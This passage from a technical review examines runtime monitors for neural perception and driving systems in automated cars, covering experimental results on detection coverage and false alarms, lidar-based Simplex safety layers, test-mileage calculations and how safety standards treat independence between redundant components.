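| All three | 48% | 39% | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The three monitors caught similar shares of the errors, but only the feature monitor was clearly better than chance. The other two rejected correct and incorrect outputs at almost the same rate, as random alarms would.

Together, the three kinds of monitor caught 48% of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that they complement each other. This is close to the 51% they would have caught if they had missed errors independently. The monitors mostly caught different errors, but random alarms would too, so this is weak evidence that the flight-position and image-statistics monitors each detect a particular kind of failure. The combination also rejected 39% of the correct outputs, and Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low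 for a safety-critical system.

They then degraded the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The flight data stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows the results at the highest severity.

| Change to the image | Detector's failure rate | Feature monitor, coverage | Feature monitor, false-alarm rate | Image statistics, coverage | Image statistics, false-alarm rate |
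|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 8% | 20% | 19% |
| Fog | 29% | 27% | 13% | 96% | 94% |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 20% | 18% | 70% | 73% |
| Brightness | 61% | 34% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 62% | 21% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | 82% | 6% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

The feature monitor's coverage rose to about a third for the brightness change and dropped to about 6% for noise. As the noise increased from none to the highest level, the share of images on which the detector failed rose from 20% to 82%. The share on which the monitor caught a failure stayed between 4% and 5%, so nearly all of the additional failures were silent.

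Under the strongest noise, using the monitor's alarms to decide which outputs to trust was worse than ignoring them. The monitor rejected 46% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones. The detector was wrong 36% of the time when the monitor raised an alarm and 89% of the time when it raised no alarm.

Besides the close coupling to the detector that Dario and colleagues blame, a likely and more specific cause is that the monitor examines only the features of boxes the detector has drawn. If noise makes the detector miss the runway and return no box, the monitor has nothing to examine and raises no alarm. Correct outputs always contain a box, and noise can push its features outside the normal range. This would explain why most alarms fell on correct outputs. The paper does not separate missed runways from false boxes, so this explanation is untested.

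The image-statistics monitor caught every error under the strongest noise, but only because it rejected every image. Rejecting them all may be right, since the detector was wrong on 82% of them. That is harder to justify in fog, where the detector was right on 71% of the images and the monitor rejected 94% of those correct outputs. With frosted blur, the monitor rejected a slightly larger share of correct outputs than of wrong ones.

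The images were all synthetic, and both monitors were simple by current standards. The monitor that Keser and Knoll trained on failure labels, for instance, reads features from the whole image, so it can react to a missed object. The noise figures show how badly one feature monitor can fail, but they may not be typical of all monitors that read internal layers.

### A monitor for a controller that keeps learning

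The runway experiment kept the detector fixed and changed the images. Terrosi and colleagues instead kept the test conditions and the monitor fixed while the primary system continued to learn. That system was a neural network that steered a simulated car directly from sensor data, so a failure was an action that would lead to a crash, not an incorrect description of the surroundings.

The monitor had no learned parts, so it shared no training data with the controller. It also used a different sensor, lidar, and compared two successive scans to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead. If the car came too close to an object to brake normally, the monitor triggered emergency braking.

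Terrosi and colleagues saved the controller at five points in its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. To check whether the monitor could prevent a particular crash, the researchers then replayed the same drive with the monitor and let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Detection coverage here means the share of crashes prevented, so it depends on the braking as well as the alarm.

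The table gives the results for the default level of traffic.

| Version of the controller | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Detection coverage | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |

Training reduced the controller's crash rate from 0.95 to 0.29 per kilometre, though not steadily. The last version was much safer than the second when driving alone, but no safer with the monitor. Between these two versions, the crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.38 to 0.17 per kilometre, while those it could not prevent stayed at about 0.12. In effect, the controller learned over this period to avoid only the kinds of crash the monitor was already preventing.

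In heavier traffic, the last version was worse than the second when paired with the monitor. With twice as many vehicles on the road, it had 26% fewer crashes than the second version without the monitor, but 18% more with it. Averaged over the four levels of traffic, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 per kilometre for the second version to 0.174 for the last. Assuming that the monitor's coverage would stay the same as measured with the second version would have led an engineer to predict a drop to 0.107.

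False alarms are easy to count during ordinary driving, but their rate would not have revealed that coverage had dropped by a quarter. In the default traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm on 0.7% of time steps with the second version and on 0.6% with the last.

Shared training data also can't explain the lost coverage, because the monitor had none. A monitor network could lose coverage in the same way after an update to its primary network, even if the two learned from separate data, so a drop in coverage does not show that shared data caused it.

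The simulated car was very immature and crashed far more often than any car on the road. Terrosi and colleagues chose this stage to get enough crashes to count, and they present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of its size in real vehicles. They followed only one training run and report no confidence intervals, so the small rise from 0.120 to 0.125 in the default traffic may be due to chance. The drop in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57 is much larger, and coverage fell similarly at every level of traffic. The two-second limit may also have lowered coverage, since earlier braking might have prevented more crashes.

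### The test that is still needed

In all the experiments, separately measured failure rates and coverage were an unreliable basis for predicting joint failures. The predictions were too low for the 27 programs, the image classifiers and the simulated car. In the runway experiment, they could be too low or too high. If the feature monitor had kept its original coverage of 20%, the residual hazard under the strongest noise would have been 0.65, but it was 0.77. Under the strongest brightness change, it would have been 0.49, but it was 0.40.

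None of these experiments tests whether a monitor network misses more of its primary network's failures because the two networks learned from the same data. Knight and Leveson, Gottschalk and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues all compared two systems that did the same task. The runway and driving experiments used real monitors, but those monitors had not learned from examples of failure.

Two experiments described earlier come closer to measuring the effect of shared training data, but neither isolates it. In the ConfidNet tests, the held-out set was much smaller than the training set, which could hide any benefit of training the monitor on separate data. Rabiee and Biswas tested their monitor in an unfamiliar neighbourhood, but had no monitor trained on different data to compare it with.

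A direct test would use one frozen detector and two monitors with the same design and the same number of failure labels. One monitor would learn from the recordings that trained the detector, and the other from recordings made in other places and labelled by other people. Researchers would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate and count how many of the detector's failures each one caught on a third set of recordings. The difference would measure the effect of shared data. The third set would need many failures, because even with 400, each monitor's coverage could be uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

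## Ways to make the monitor fail on different inputs

A monitor is most useful when it works well on the inputs where the primary network works badly. Developers have tried training the two networks to make different mistakes, giving the monitor features learned from other data, adding another kind of sensor, and using simple checks that do not learn to recognise objects. Each approach removes only some of the shared causes of failure.

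### Training two networks to differ

Gottschalk and colleagues trained two classifiers together and added a penalty for sharing a wrong answer. Call the networks A and B and their answers for an image a and b. Let p_B(a) be the probability that B gives to A's answer, and p_A(b) the reverse. Over M training images, the penalty is

J = −(1/M) × Σ [w_A × ln(1 − p_B(a)) + w_B × ln(1 − p_A(b))]

where w_A is 1 if A is wrong and 0 if it is right, and likewise for w_B. Suppose A reads a handwritten "q" as "g". If B gives "g" a probability of 0.9, the first term adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the sum. If B gives "g" a probability of 0.1, it adds only about 0.1. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ × J, so a larger λ puts more weight on being different. B can lower the penalty by choosing the right letter, but also by choosing another wrong one.

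Without the penalty, two networks that read handwritten letters had an average accuracy of just over 91%, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.7. Adding their class probabilities and choosing the class with the highest total gave a joint accuracy of 93.5%. A mild penalty (λ = 7.5) reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised joint accuracy by almost one percentage point, although the individual networks became slightly less accurate. A very strong penalty (λ = 200) reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell to about 72%.

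An experiment with five networks shows how the accuracy was lost. At λ = 10, at least one network was right on 97% of the letters, compared with 96% for networks trained separately. At λ = 100, one network kept an accuracy of 91% while the others dropped to between 39% and 73%, and at least one was right on only 93% of the letters. The weakened networks often made errors on the same letters, so the group gained little variety despite the lost accuracy. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising the correlation directly, which made some correlations negative but improved the group's results even less.

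The penalty also helped least with confident errors, where a monitor is needed most. When the letters were sorted into eight groups by uncertainty, the mild penalty reduced the correlation from 0.44 to 0.07 in the most uncertain group but left it at 1.0 in the two most confident groups. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, the correlation in the most confident group fell only from 1.0 to 0.89.

In the experiment where five networks saw a digit from different angles, the average correlation was already 0.25 without the penalty. Adding the penalty with λ = 10 reduced it to 0.22 but didn't make it any more likely that at least one network was right.

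This method requires training both networks together, so a carmaker cannot apply it to a finished detector. It is also designed for networks that do the same task. Failure labels already train a monitor network to raise its score where the primary network fails, so the penalty mainly matters when the monitor is a second detector.

### Features learned from other data

To catch misses that leave no trace in the detector's internal layers, Zimmermann and colleagues use features from DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabeled images. Their method, knowledge-guided failure prediction (KGFP), compares DINO's features with those of the detector YOLOv8 and treats a mismatch as a sign that YOLOv8 has missed a person.

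YOLOv8 supplies features at three resolutions, for small, medium and large objects. DINO supplies 768 numbers that describe the whole image. KGFP combines the detector's features and relates them to DINO's through attention layers, which learn how much weight to give each part of their input. Two encoders then produce 64 numbers for each side, d for the detector and w for DINO. The score is the cosine of the angle between these two lists:

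s = (d · w) / (‖d‖ × ‖w‖)

Training raises s on images where YOLOv8 found everyone and lowers it on images where YOLOv8 missed at least one person. The monitor raises an alarm if s is below 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers are usually almost at right angles, which puts s near zero. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore expect the monitor to raise an alarm by default when the features are meaningless.

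They froze both large models and trained only the parts that compare them. They took the failure labels from 90% of the 64,115 COCO photographs of people on which YOLOv8 had also trained. They used the other 10% to set a threshold at which 5% of images without a miss would cause a false alarm, and kept it for all the tests.

The next table shows the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. Without a monitor, the system accepts every image. The last column gives the best result among five other methods, and the best method differs from row to row.

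| Type of image | No monitor | KGFP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (COCO) | 64.3% | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Crafts and toys | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 33.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 15.4% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Average of the six shifted types | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

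KGFP raises the percentages by rejecting images in which YOLOv8 missed people, not by helping YOLOv8 find more of them. On ordinary photographs, the share of people missed in accepted images fell from 35.7% to 15.5%, a reduction of more than half. On the shifted images it fell from 70.9% to 65.8%, a reduction of about 7%, so YOLOv8 still missed roughly two thirds of the people in accepted images. In the paper's conclusion, recall is also about 85% on new types of image, but in its results table the figure is 34.2%.

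In rain, snow and fog, which are closer to driving conditions than cartoons or tattoos, KGFP reduced the missed share by about 16%. This benefit was far smaller than on familiar photographs.

The fixed threshold may be too lenient for shifted images, which would explain part of the drop. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell from 0.929 to 0.803, so KGFP ranked the shifted images less well, though its scores were still useful. Shared training data is another plausible cause, because KGFP was trained on YOLOv8's failures on COCO photographs and not on any failures on sketches. Confirming this would require a second version of KGFP trained on failures from other data.

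Two simpler methods, KNN and ViM, did better on sketches without using failure labels. KNN measures how far an image's features are from the nearest training examples, and ViM measures how much of the features falls outside the training data's main patterns of variation. Both detect unfamiliarity, which helped on sketches but was almost useless on ordinary photographs, where their AUROC was about 0.54. They could complement KGFP, but combining monitors also combines their false alarms, as the runway experiment showed.

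It is also unclear how much of KGFP's result is due to DINO. A monitor trained on failure labels with DINO's features alone reached 69.1% on ordinary photographs, so the detector's features matter. But the comparison doesn't include a monitor trained on the same labels with YOLOv8's features alone. Replacing DINO with three other general-purpose models changed the result by less than one percentage point.

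The main drawback is the extra computing time needed to run a second large model on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay this adds. They suggest running the monitor only every few frames, which would reduce computation but could delay an alarm. KGFP also needs access to the detector's internal layers, and it still uses the same camera as the detector.

### Another kind of sensor

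A different sensor can supply information that the camera never recorded. Possenti and colleagues describe what each of the three main sensors contributes and what degrades it.

| Sensor | What it contributes | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fine detail and the appearance of objects | Darkness, glare, fog, drops or dirt on the lens |
| Lidar | Accurate distances and shapes, even in the dark | Fog, rain, snow, dirt, surfaces that absorb laser light |
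| Radar | Distance and speed, even in the dark and in most weather | Reflections that create false objects, other radars, dirt on the cover |

Lidar is a good check on a camera at night or in low sun, but much less so in fog. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) estimate as a rule of thumb that a lidar's range shrinks to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. A lidar that reaches 75 metres in clear air would reach 7.5 metres in haze and less than one metre in dense fog. Radar would be the better second sensor in those conditions.

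Giving the monitor a separate sensor brings only a partial benefit, even in clear air, as the city-driving data from Cao and colleagues showed. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the coverage of a lidar monitor still varied.

The benefit also depends on where the system combines the data. If a single network turns camera and lidar data into one list of objects, an error in that network affects the whole output. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that this design offers no redundancy that developers could use to reduce testing. Lidar can act as a check only if the system processes its data separately until it compares the results.

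Possenti and colleagues divide sensor faults into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of these. Many hardware faults are specific to one sensor, such as dead pixels in a camera or a worn scanning mirror in a lidar. But the following kinds can occur in all three:

- Vibration can shift a sensor's position or angle relative to the others.
- Timing errors can give data the wrong timestamp.
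- A driver or communication program can crash and stop sending data.
- Software can lose packets of data or put frames in the wrong order.

Sensors with separate clocks are unlikely to drift in the same way, but if one clock supplies every timestamp, a single error affects them all. When a vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second, a timing error of 0.1 seconds puts a stationary object two metres from where it should be. If the camera and lidar have the same error, both give the same wrong position, so comparing them raises no alarm. If only one has the error, their positions differ, which reveals the fault but may also cause false alarms on every object.

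Adding a sensor can introduce a new fault; for example, a lidar's laser can permanently damage pixels in a camera's image sensor. Possenti and colleagues also list faults that make each other worse, such as a misaligned sensor in fog, which leaves the system with fewer clear points for matching the two sensors' views.

Existing software can add artificial faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, with 94 routines and four levels of severity. Developers could use it to give the primary network and the monitor the same fault at the same moment. However, the routines imitate the symptoms of faults, so a real timing fault may behave differently from a simulated one.

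### Checks on the camera stream

Some monitors check whether each camera is delivering a usable video stream, rather than judging what is in the picture. One example is *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, part of chip maker NVIDIA's safety software. In a learning phase, SAIM records normal values of image-quality measures for each camera. It then compares every frame with these values and reports the camera as invalid if frames deviate strongly, if something covers or fogs the lens, if the connection fails, or if too many pieces of the video are missing. It reports the camera as valid again when the stream returns to normal.

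These checks need no failure labels and do not depend on which detector uses the video, so they stay valid when a developer updates the detector. They can catch faults that would disable both a camera detector and a monitor network reading the same images. But a sharp, well-lit image of a pedestrian passes every check even if the detector misses that pedestrian.

This method can learn blind spots too. If a camera is slightly out of focus during the learning phase, the monitor will treat the blur as normal. It may also raise a false alarm when an unusual but usable scene falls outside the recorded range.

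### Rules about how detections behave

Other checks test the detector's output against a written rule. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a system called FAME that automatically generates monitor code from such rules. Engineers write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for specifying how measured values may change over time.

The test rule applied to any object that the detector labelled as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. While the object stayed in that area, the detector had to report it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector, and under one megabyte of memory.

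Yang and Wang tested the monitor with the detector YOLOv4 in a driving simulator. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed the requirement 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one case, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor had a record of the pedestrian from before the glare, so it could raise an alarm when the pedestrian disappeared from the detector's output.

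The detection coverage of 94% is high compared with most of the monitor networks described earlier, but it measures something easier, because Yang and Wang counted failures with the same rule that the monitor checks. In another of the 29 cases, the detector never lost the pedestrian, but its confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames while the pedestrian was behind a mailbox. The result mostly confirms that the monitor applies its rule correctly, and gives little information about how many dangerous errors break the rule.

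The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 easy runs, but with that sample size, the true rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs at 95% confidence. Yang and Wang do not give a false-alarm rate for the difficult runs, where fog and flickering detections would make false alarms more likely.

In both missed failures, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians, so it did not cover these. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the detector must never label a true pedestrian as a statue. This works in a simulator, where the true label is known, but a monitor on the road doesn't have the true label, so adding the rule is not enough to close the gap.

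A rule like this is not learned from data, so it cannot pick up a gap in the training data. But it checks only what the detector outputs, so, like other checks based on successive frames, it cannot catch a pedestrian the detector never finds.

### Detecting obstacles by geometry

*Perception Simplex* avoids this dependence by detecting obstacles itself, using a method simple enough that the conditions under which it works can be proven. It is named after the simplex architecture in control engineering, in which a simple, proven controller takes over from a complex one when necessary. Bansal and colleagues surveyed four fatal crashes involving automated driving and found that the systems had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it. In one crash, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored the person.

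To avoid a collision, a car has to detect that something is in the way and how far away it is, but it doesn't have to identify the object. For example, it can mistake a pedestrian for a statue and still detect an obstacle. The safety layer therefore uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, rather than a neural network, to separate the road from the objects on it in lidar data.

The lidar sends out beams stacked one above another, so each direction gives a column of points. Starting with the lowest point, the algorithm computes the slope between each pair of neighbouring points:

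α = atan2(Δz, Δx)

Here Δz is their difference in height and Δx is their difference in horizontal distance. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair to the next, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle.

This rule is simple enough to allow a proof. Suppose two beams hit an upright obstacle on a flat road. The slope is 0 degrees on the road in front of the obstacle and 90 degrees between the two points on it. The slope from the last road point to the lower obstacle point lies between these values. At least one of the two changes in slope must therefore be 45 degrees or more, which is well above the threshold. The algorithm detects the obstacle whatever its colour, type or clothing, and whether or not anyone has recorded such an object before.

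A low or distant obstacle may catch only one beam, and the proof then needs a further condition. Bansal and colleagues turn the result into a minimum height that increases with distance. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and its position on the car. They extend the analysis to sloping roads, leaning obstacles, gaps under an obstacle and small measurement errors. For one real lidar, the minimum height was below half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres.

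An equivalent proof for a perception network would have to cover millions of weights and every image the camera could take. Bansal and colleagues write that such a proof is not yet possible for deep-learning perception. The simplicity that makes a proof possible for their check also prevents the check from reading a red light, recognising that a parked car is about to pull out, or telling a plastic bag from a rock.

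When the safety layer finds an obstacle that the main perception system has missed, and the car could hit it before stopping, it applies the brakes. The distance the car needs is

D = vL + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, L the computing delay and a the deceleration. In the simulated setup, with a delay of 0.01 seconds and a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. The stopping distance at that speed is about 21 metres. The lidar itself reached 100 metres, so the limit came from the distance at which the algorithm was sure to detect the obstacle, which was 0.75 metres tall.

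Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car could have hit. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections and left 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes in successive frames, so they found no missed obstacles. The same vehicle could be counted again in the next frame, and the test did not count false alarms.

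In the simulator, the researchers deleted an obstacle from the main system's output and varied the car's speed and distance. Below the speed limit, the safety layer gave the same outcomes as braking hard from the start, but above it, the safety layer led to more collisions. The simulations support the calculation for one stationary vehicle in the car's path.

The guarantee has conditions:

- The laser light must return strongly enough from every solid surface, which excludes fog, heavy dust and some very dark, shiny or transparent objects.
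- The obstacle must be wide enough to be hit, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for the Waymo lidar.
- The lidar must record at least one point on the road in front of the obstacle.
- The obstacle must be stationary or moving away.

The proof covers the separation of road and obstacles but not the later steps that group the points and remove false detections. If the main system uses the same lidar as the safety layer, a lidar fault can affect both. The safety layer can only brake and can't steer around the obstacle.

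### Letting the safety layer use a learned output

A check that reacts to every nearby obstacle makes a car brake too often. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces unnecessary braking by giving the safety layer one learned input, the position of the lanes. An undetected obstacle in the car's own lane still triggers braking. One in a neighbouring lane only makes the car ease off the accelerator, and the safety layer ignores anything further away.

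Safety standards normally forbid a proven layer from relying on unproven outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* derives when an exception is possible, based on a map of which functions use each other's outputs:

- The safety layer may use a function if no chain of information connects it to the obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection is the example.
- It may not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector. A fault there could corrupt the detector and the safety layer together.
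- The analysis excludes functions that use the detector's output, because they would create a loop.

Under this rule, the safety layer could not rely on KGFP or any other monitor that reads the detector's internal layers, because those layers feed into the detector's output.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design with ten simulated runs per setting. When the main system missed an obstacle close to the car's lane, *Perception Simplex* completed the route in one run out of ten and the new design in seven, with no collisions with either. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time without a safety design. With either safety design, it stopped in time but could not continue. In a different simulator, where the safety layer could also send the obstacle's position back to the planner, the car completed 29 of 39 routes, sometimes by changing lanes early enough.

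These gains cost some protection if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same for an obstacle error, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer. If both errors are present, the probability of an unsafe action is

| Design | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.60 |
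| *Perception Simplex* | f₁ | 0.20 |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.40 |

The example uses made-up values of 0.2 for f₁ and 0.5 for both f₂ and f₃. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and note that neither design guarantees safety when both functions fail. In the example, however, the risk doubles, so the size of the increase depends on how often a lane error misleads the safety layer in practice.

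The risk also depends on how often the two errors coincide. In this analysis, two functions are "independent" if neither uses the other's output, but their errors can still be correlated. In the main experiment, a single end-to-end driving network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun could corrupt both at once, and the safety layer might then miss a car, misjudge the lane, and fail to brake.

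## What evidence justifies relying on the pair

Developers who add a monitor usually want to replace one extreme claim about the whole system with two moderate claims that they can test separately, because testing the whole system directly takes an enormous amount of data. Terrosi and colleagues called this shortcut illusory because a monitor's coverage depends on the primary network.

### How much testing independence would save

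Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that amount for a car that relies on cameras. German roads had about four deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable case, an automated car has to be ten times as safe, and perception errors are allowed to cause half of the remaining deaths. The perception system may then cause at most one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres.

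If the true rate is p per kilometre, the chance of driving N kilometres without a fatal accident is (1 − p)ᴺ. An accident-free test shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below p if this chance is at most 5%, which gives

N ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

With p at one in 5 billion, the car has to drive 15 billion kilometres without a fatal accident. At one labelled image for every ten metres, that is 1.5 trillion images. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

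Suppose the car has two networks that fail independently, and either one can detect an obstacle and make the car respond. If each fails with probability p, both fail together with probability p². Each network can then fail as often as once in about 71,000 kilometres, because 71,000 × 71,000 is about 5 billion. Showing that the networks meet this rate takes about 261,000 kilometres of driving per network, or 52.2 million images in total. The table gives the results for this most favourable case.

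| What the developer tests | Images needed |
|---|---|
| Whole system, directly | 1.5 trillion |
| Two networks, independent failures | 52.2 million |
| Three networks, independent failures | 1.54 million |
| Two networks, correlation 0.01 | 36.9 billion |
| Three networks, correlation 0.01 | 5.04 billion |

For two networks, a correlation of only 0.01 shrinks the reduction in test images from about 29,000-fold to about 41-fold. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the value that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between their most diverse networks, the same formula requires about 2.2 trillion images. This is more than the direct test requires, because each network has its own test set and each claim needs a higher level of confidence.

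Carmakers do use arguments of this kind. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the framework behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. Werling and colleagues estimate the failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ slightly higher than these counts suggest, at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, because a short test may miss rare failures. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail is

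p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the whole system directly would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate, which is 100 times as many.

A single shared cause can make this estimate much too low. If heavy spray blinded two of the sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the failure probability would be about ten times the estimate, and a test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis. Their full method models shared causes such as rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery.

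### Why a low correlation takes as much data to prove

Gottschalk and colleagues show that a developer saves no testing by trying to justify the smaller test with evidence that the two networks' errors are almost uncorrelated. By the joint-failure formula, both networks fail with a probability of about ρp + p². The first term is no larger than the second only if the correlation ρ is no larger than p. For the two networks above, the developer would have to show that ρ is below about 0.000014.

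Even if the true correlation is zero, a sample of N kilometres will show a small correlation by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. Showing with 95% confidence that ρ is below p therefore requires

1.645/√N ≤ p, so N ≥ 2.7/p²

But the whole system has to meet a failure rate of p², here one in 5 billion kilometres. The developer would have to drive about 13.5 billion kilometres to prove the low correlation, compared with 15 billion for the direct test.

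The formula is only approximate when joint failures are this rare, but a simpler calculation shows the same problem. The evidence about correlation comes from how often both networks fail together. If the acceptable rate is one joint failure in 5 billion kilometres, a test of a few hundred thousand kilometres will almost certainly include no joint failures, even if the true rate is 100 times the acceptable one.

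The same limit applies to a monitor. Let h be the highest acceptable residual hazard and P(F) the primary failure rate. The monitor may then miss at most a share h/P(F) of the failures. To show this with 95% confidence, it has to catch about 3 × P(F)/h failures in a row. Since only a share P(F) of inputs are failures, collecting that many takes

(3 × P(F)/h) / P(F) = 3/h inputs

which is what a direct test of the pair takes. If the primary network fails once in 1,000 inputs and silent failures may occur once in a million, the developer needs 3,000 failures, and therefore 3 million inputs.

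Developers can reduce this number by collecting data in conditions where failures are common. If fog makes up 1% of driving and the detector fails on 10% of foggy frames, collecting 300 failures in fog takes 300,000 frames of ordinary driving but only 3,000 frames recorded in fog. The developer must then weight the results by how common fog is in use, and an error in that share makes the estimate wrong too. If fog makes up 2% of driving instead of 1%, its contribution to the residual hazard doubles. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can fully describe how often each kind of input occurs on the road, so a measured failure rate is always an approximation of the rate in use.

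### What safety standards require

Safety standards rely more on searching for reasons why two components might fail together than on measuring correlation. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, and ISO 26262 is its counterpart for cars. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, explain that under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a learned component and its monitor must be sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for common-cause failures, in which one event disables both, and cascading failures, in which a fault in one spreads to the other. They then have to remove the causes.

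If they succeed, they may treat the learned component as not safety-related. The monitor must then meet the full safety integrity level (a measure of the rigour required for the hazard) that originally applied to the learned component. A simple monitor may be able to meet it, but a monitor network would face the same requirement that the learned primary network could not meet.

Part 9 of the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 also allows engineers to split a safety requirement between redundant components, so that each has to meet a lower integrity level. The components must again be sufficiently independent, and engineers have to show this by analysing dependent failures. If two networks learned from the same recordings, the analysis should include those recordings as a possible common cause of failure.

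Alternatively, Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using at least three learned components with different designs, training data and development teams. ISO 26262 treats a combination of three or more independent faults as safe, and they think it may be possible to treat simultaneous errors by three networks the same way. The difficulty is again making the networks' errors independent, which separate training data did not achieve in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments.

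Aviation also puts the strictest demands on the monitor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites aircraft guidelines that allow a system to reach level A, the highest assurance level, with a main component at level C if its monitor meets level A.

For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI. It covers harmful behaviour caused by limitations of an AI component's output, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The August 2024 draft had separate chapters on architecture and on data. Since February 2026, ISO has listed the published document as due for revision.

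### Where the rules fit trained networks badly

Many of the older rules suit hardware that wears out. A spare chip protects against wear because two identical chips usually fail at different times. A second copy of a trained network doesn't protect against the first copy's errors, because both copies always give the same wrong answer to the same image.

The rules for software don't fit well either. Burton explains that standard methods find errors such as division by zero, and engineers can still use them on the program that runs the network. But they are poorly suited to errors caused by missing training data or changed surroundings, because in those cases the program runs exactly as its programmers intended.

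Werling and colleagues see a similar mismatch in ISO 26262, which expects engineers to fix every error they identify. If a car must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate the person to within one metre, no current perception system will succeed every time. However much engineers improve the system, some new combination of conditions may still make it fail. The standard is hard to apply to a component with a known failure rate, unless the failures are random hardware failures. It also takes the description of what the car should do as given, so hitting a pothole at speed is not a malfunction if the description doesn't mention potholes.

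ISO 21448, from 2022, fills part of this gap. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but perception or decision-making is inadequate. For cars that drive without constant supervision, it suggests dividing the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each component. Werling and colleagues criticise ISO 21448 for being vague about how to do this, and ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that it has already been done. An engineer who adds a monitor needs these targets to turn an acceptable accident rate into a required detection coverage.

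### A second channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby describe one case in which engineers may multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Nobody could credibly claim that the main system had no faults, but the backup might have no design faults.

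Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B has any fault that could ever make it fail. If B has no fault, the system works. If B has one, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B has a fault, so

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

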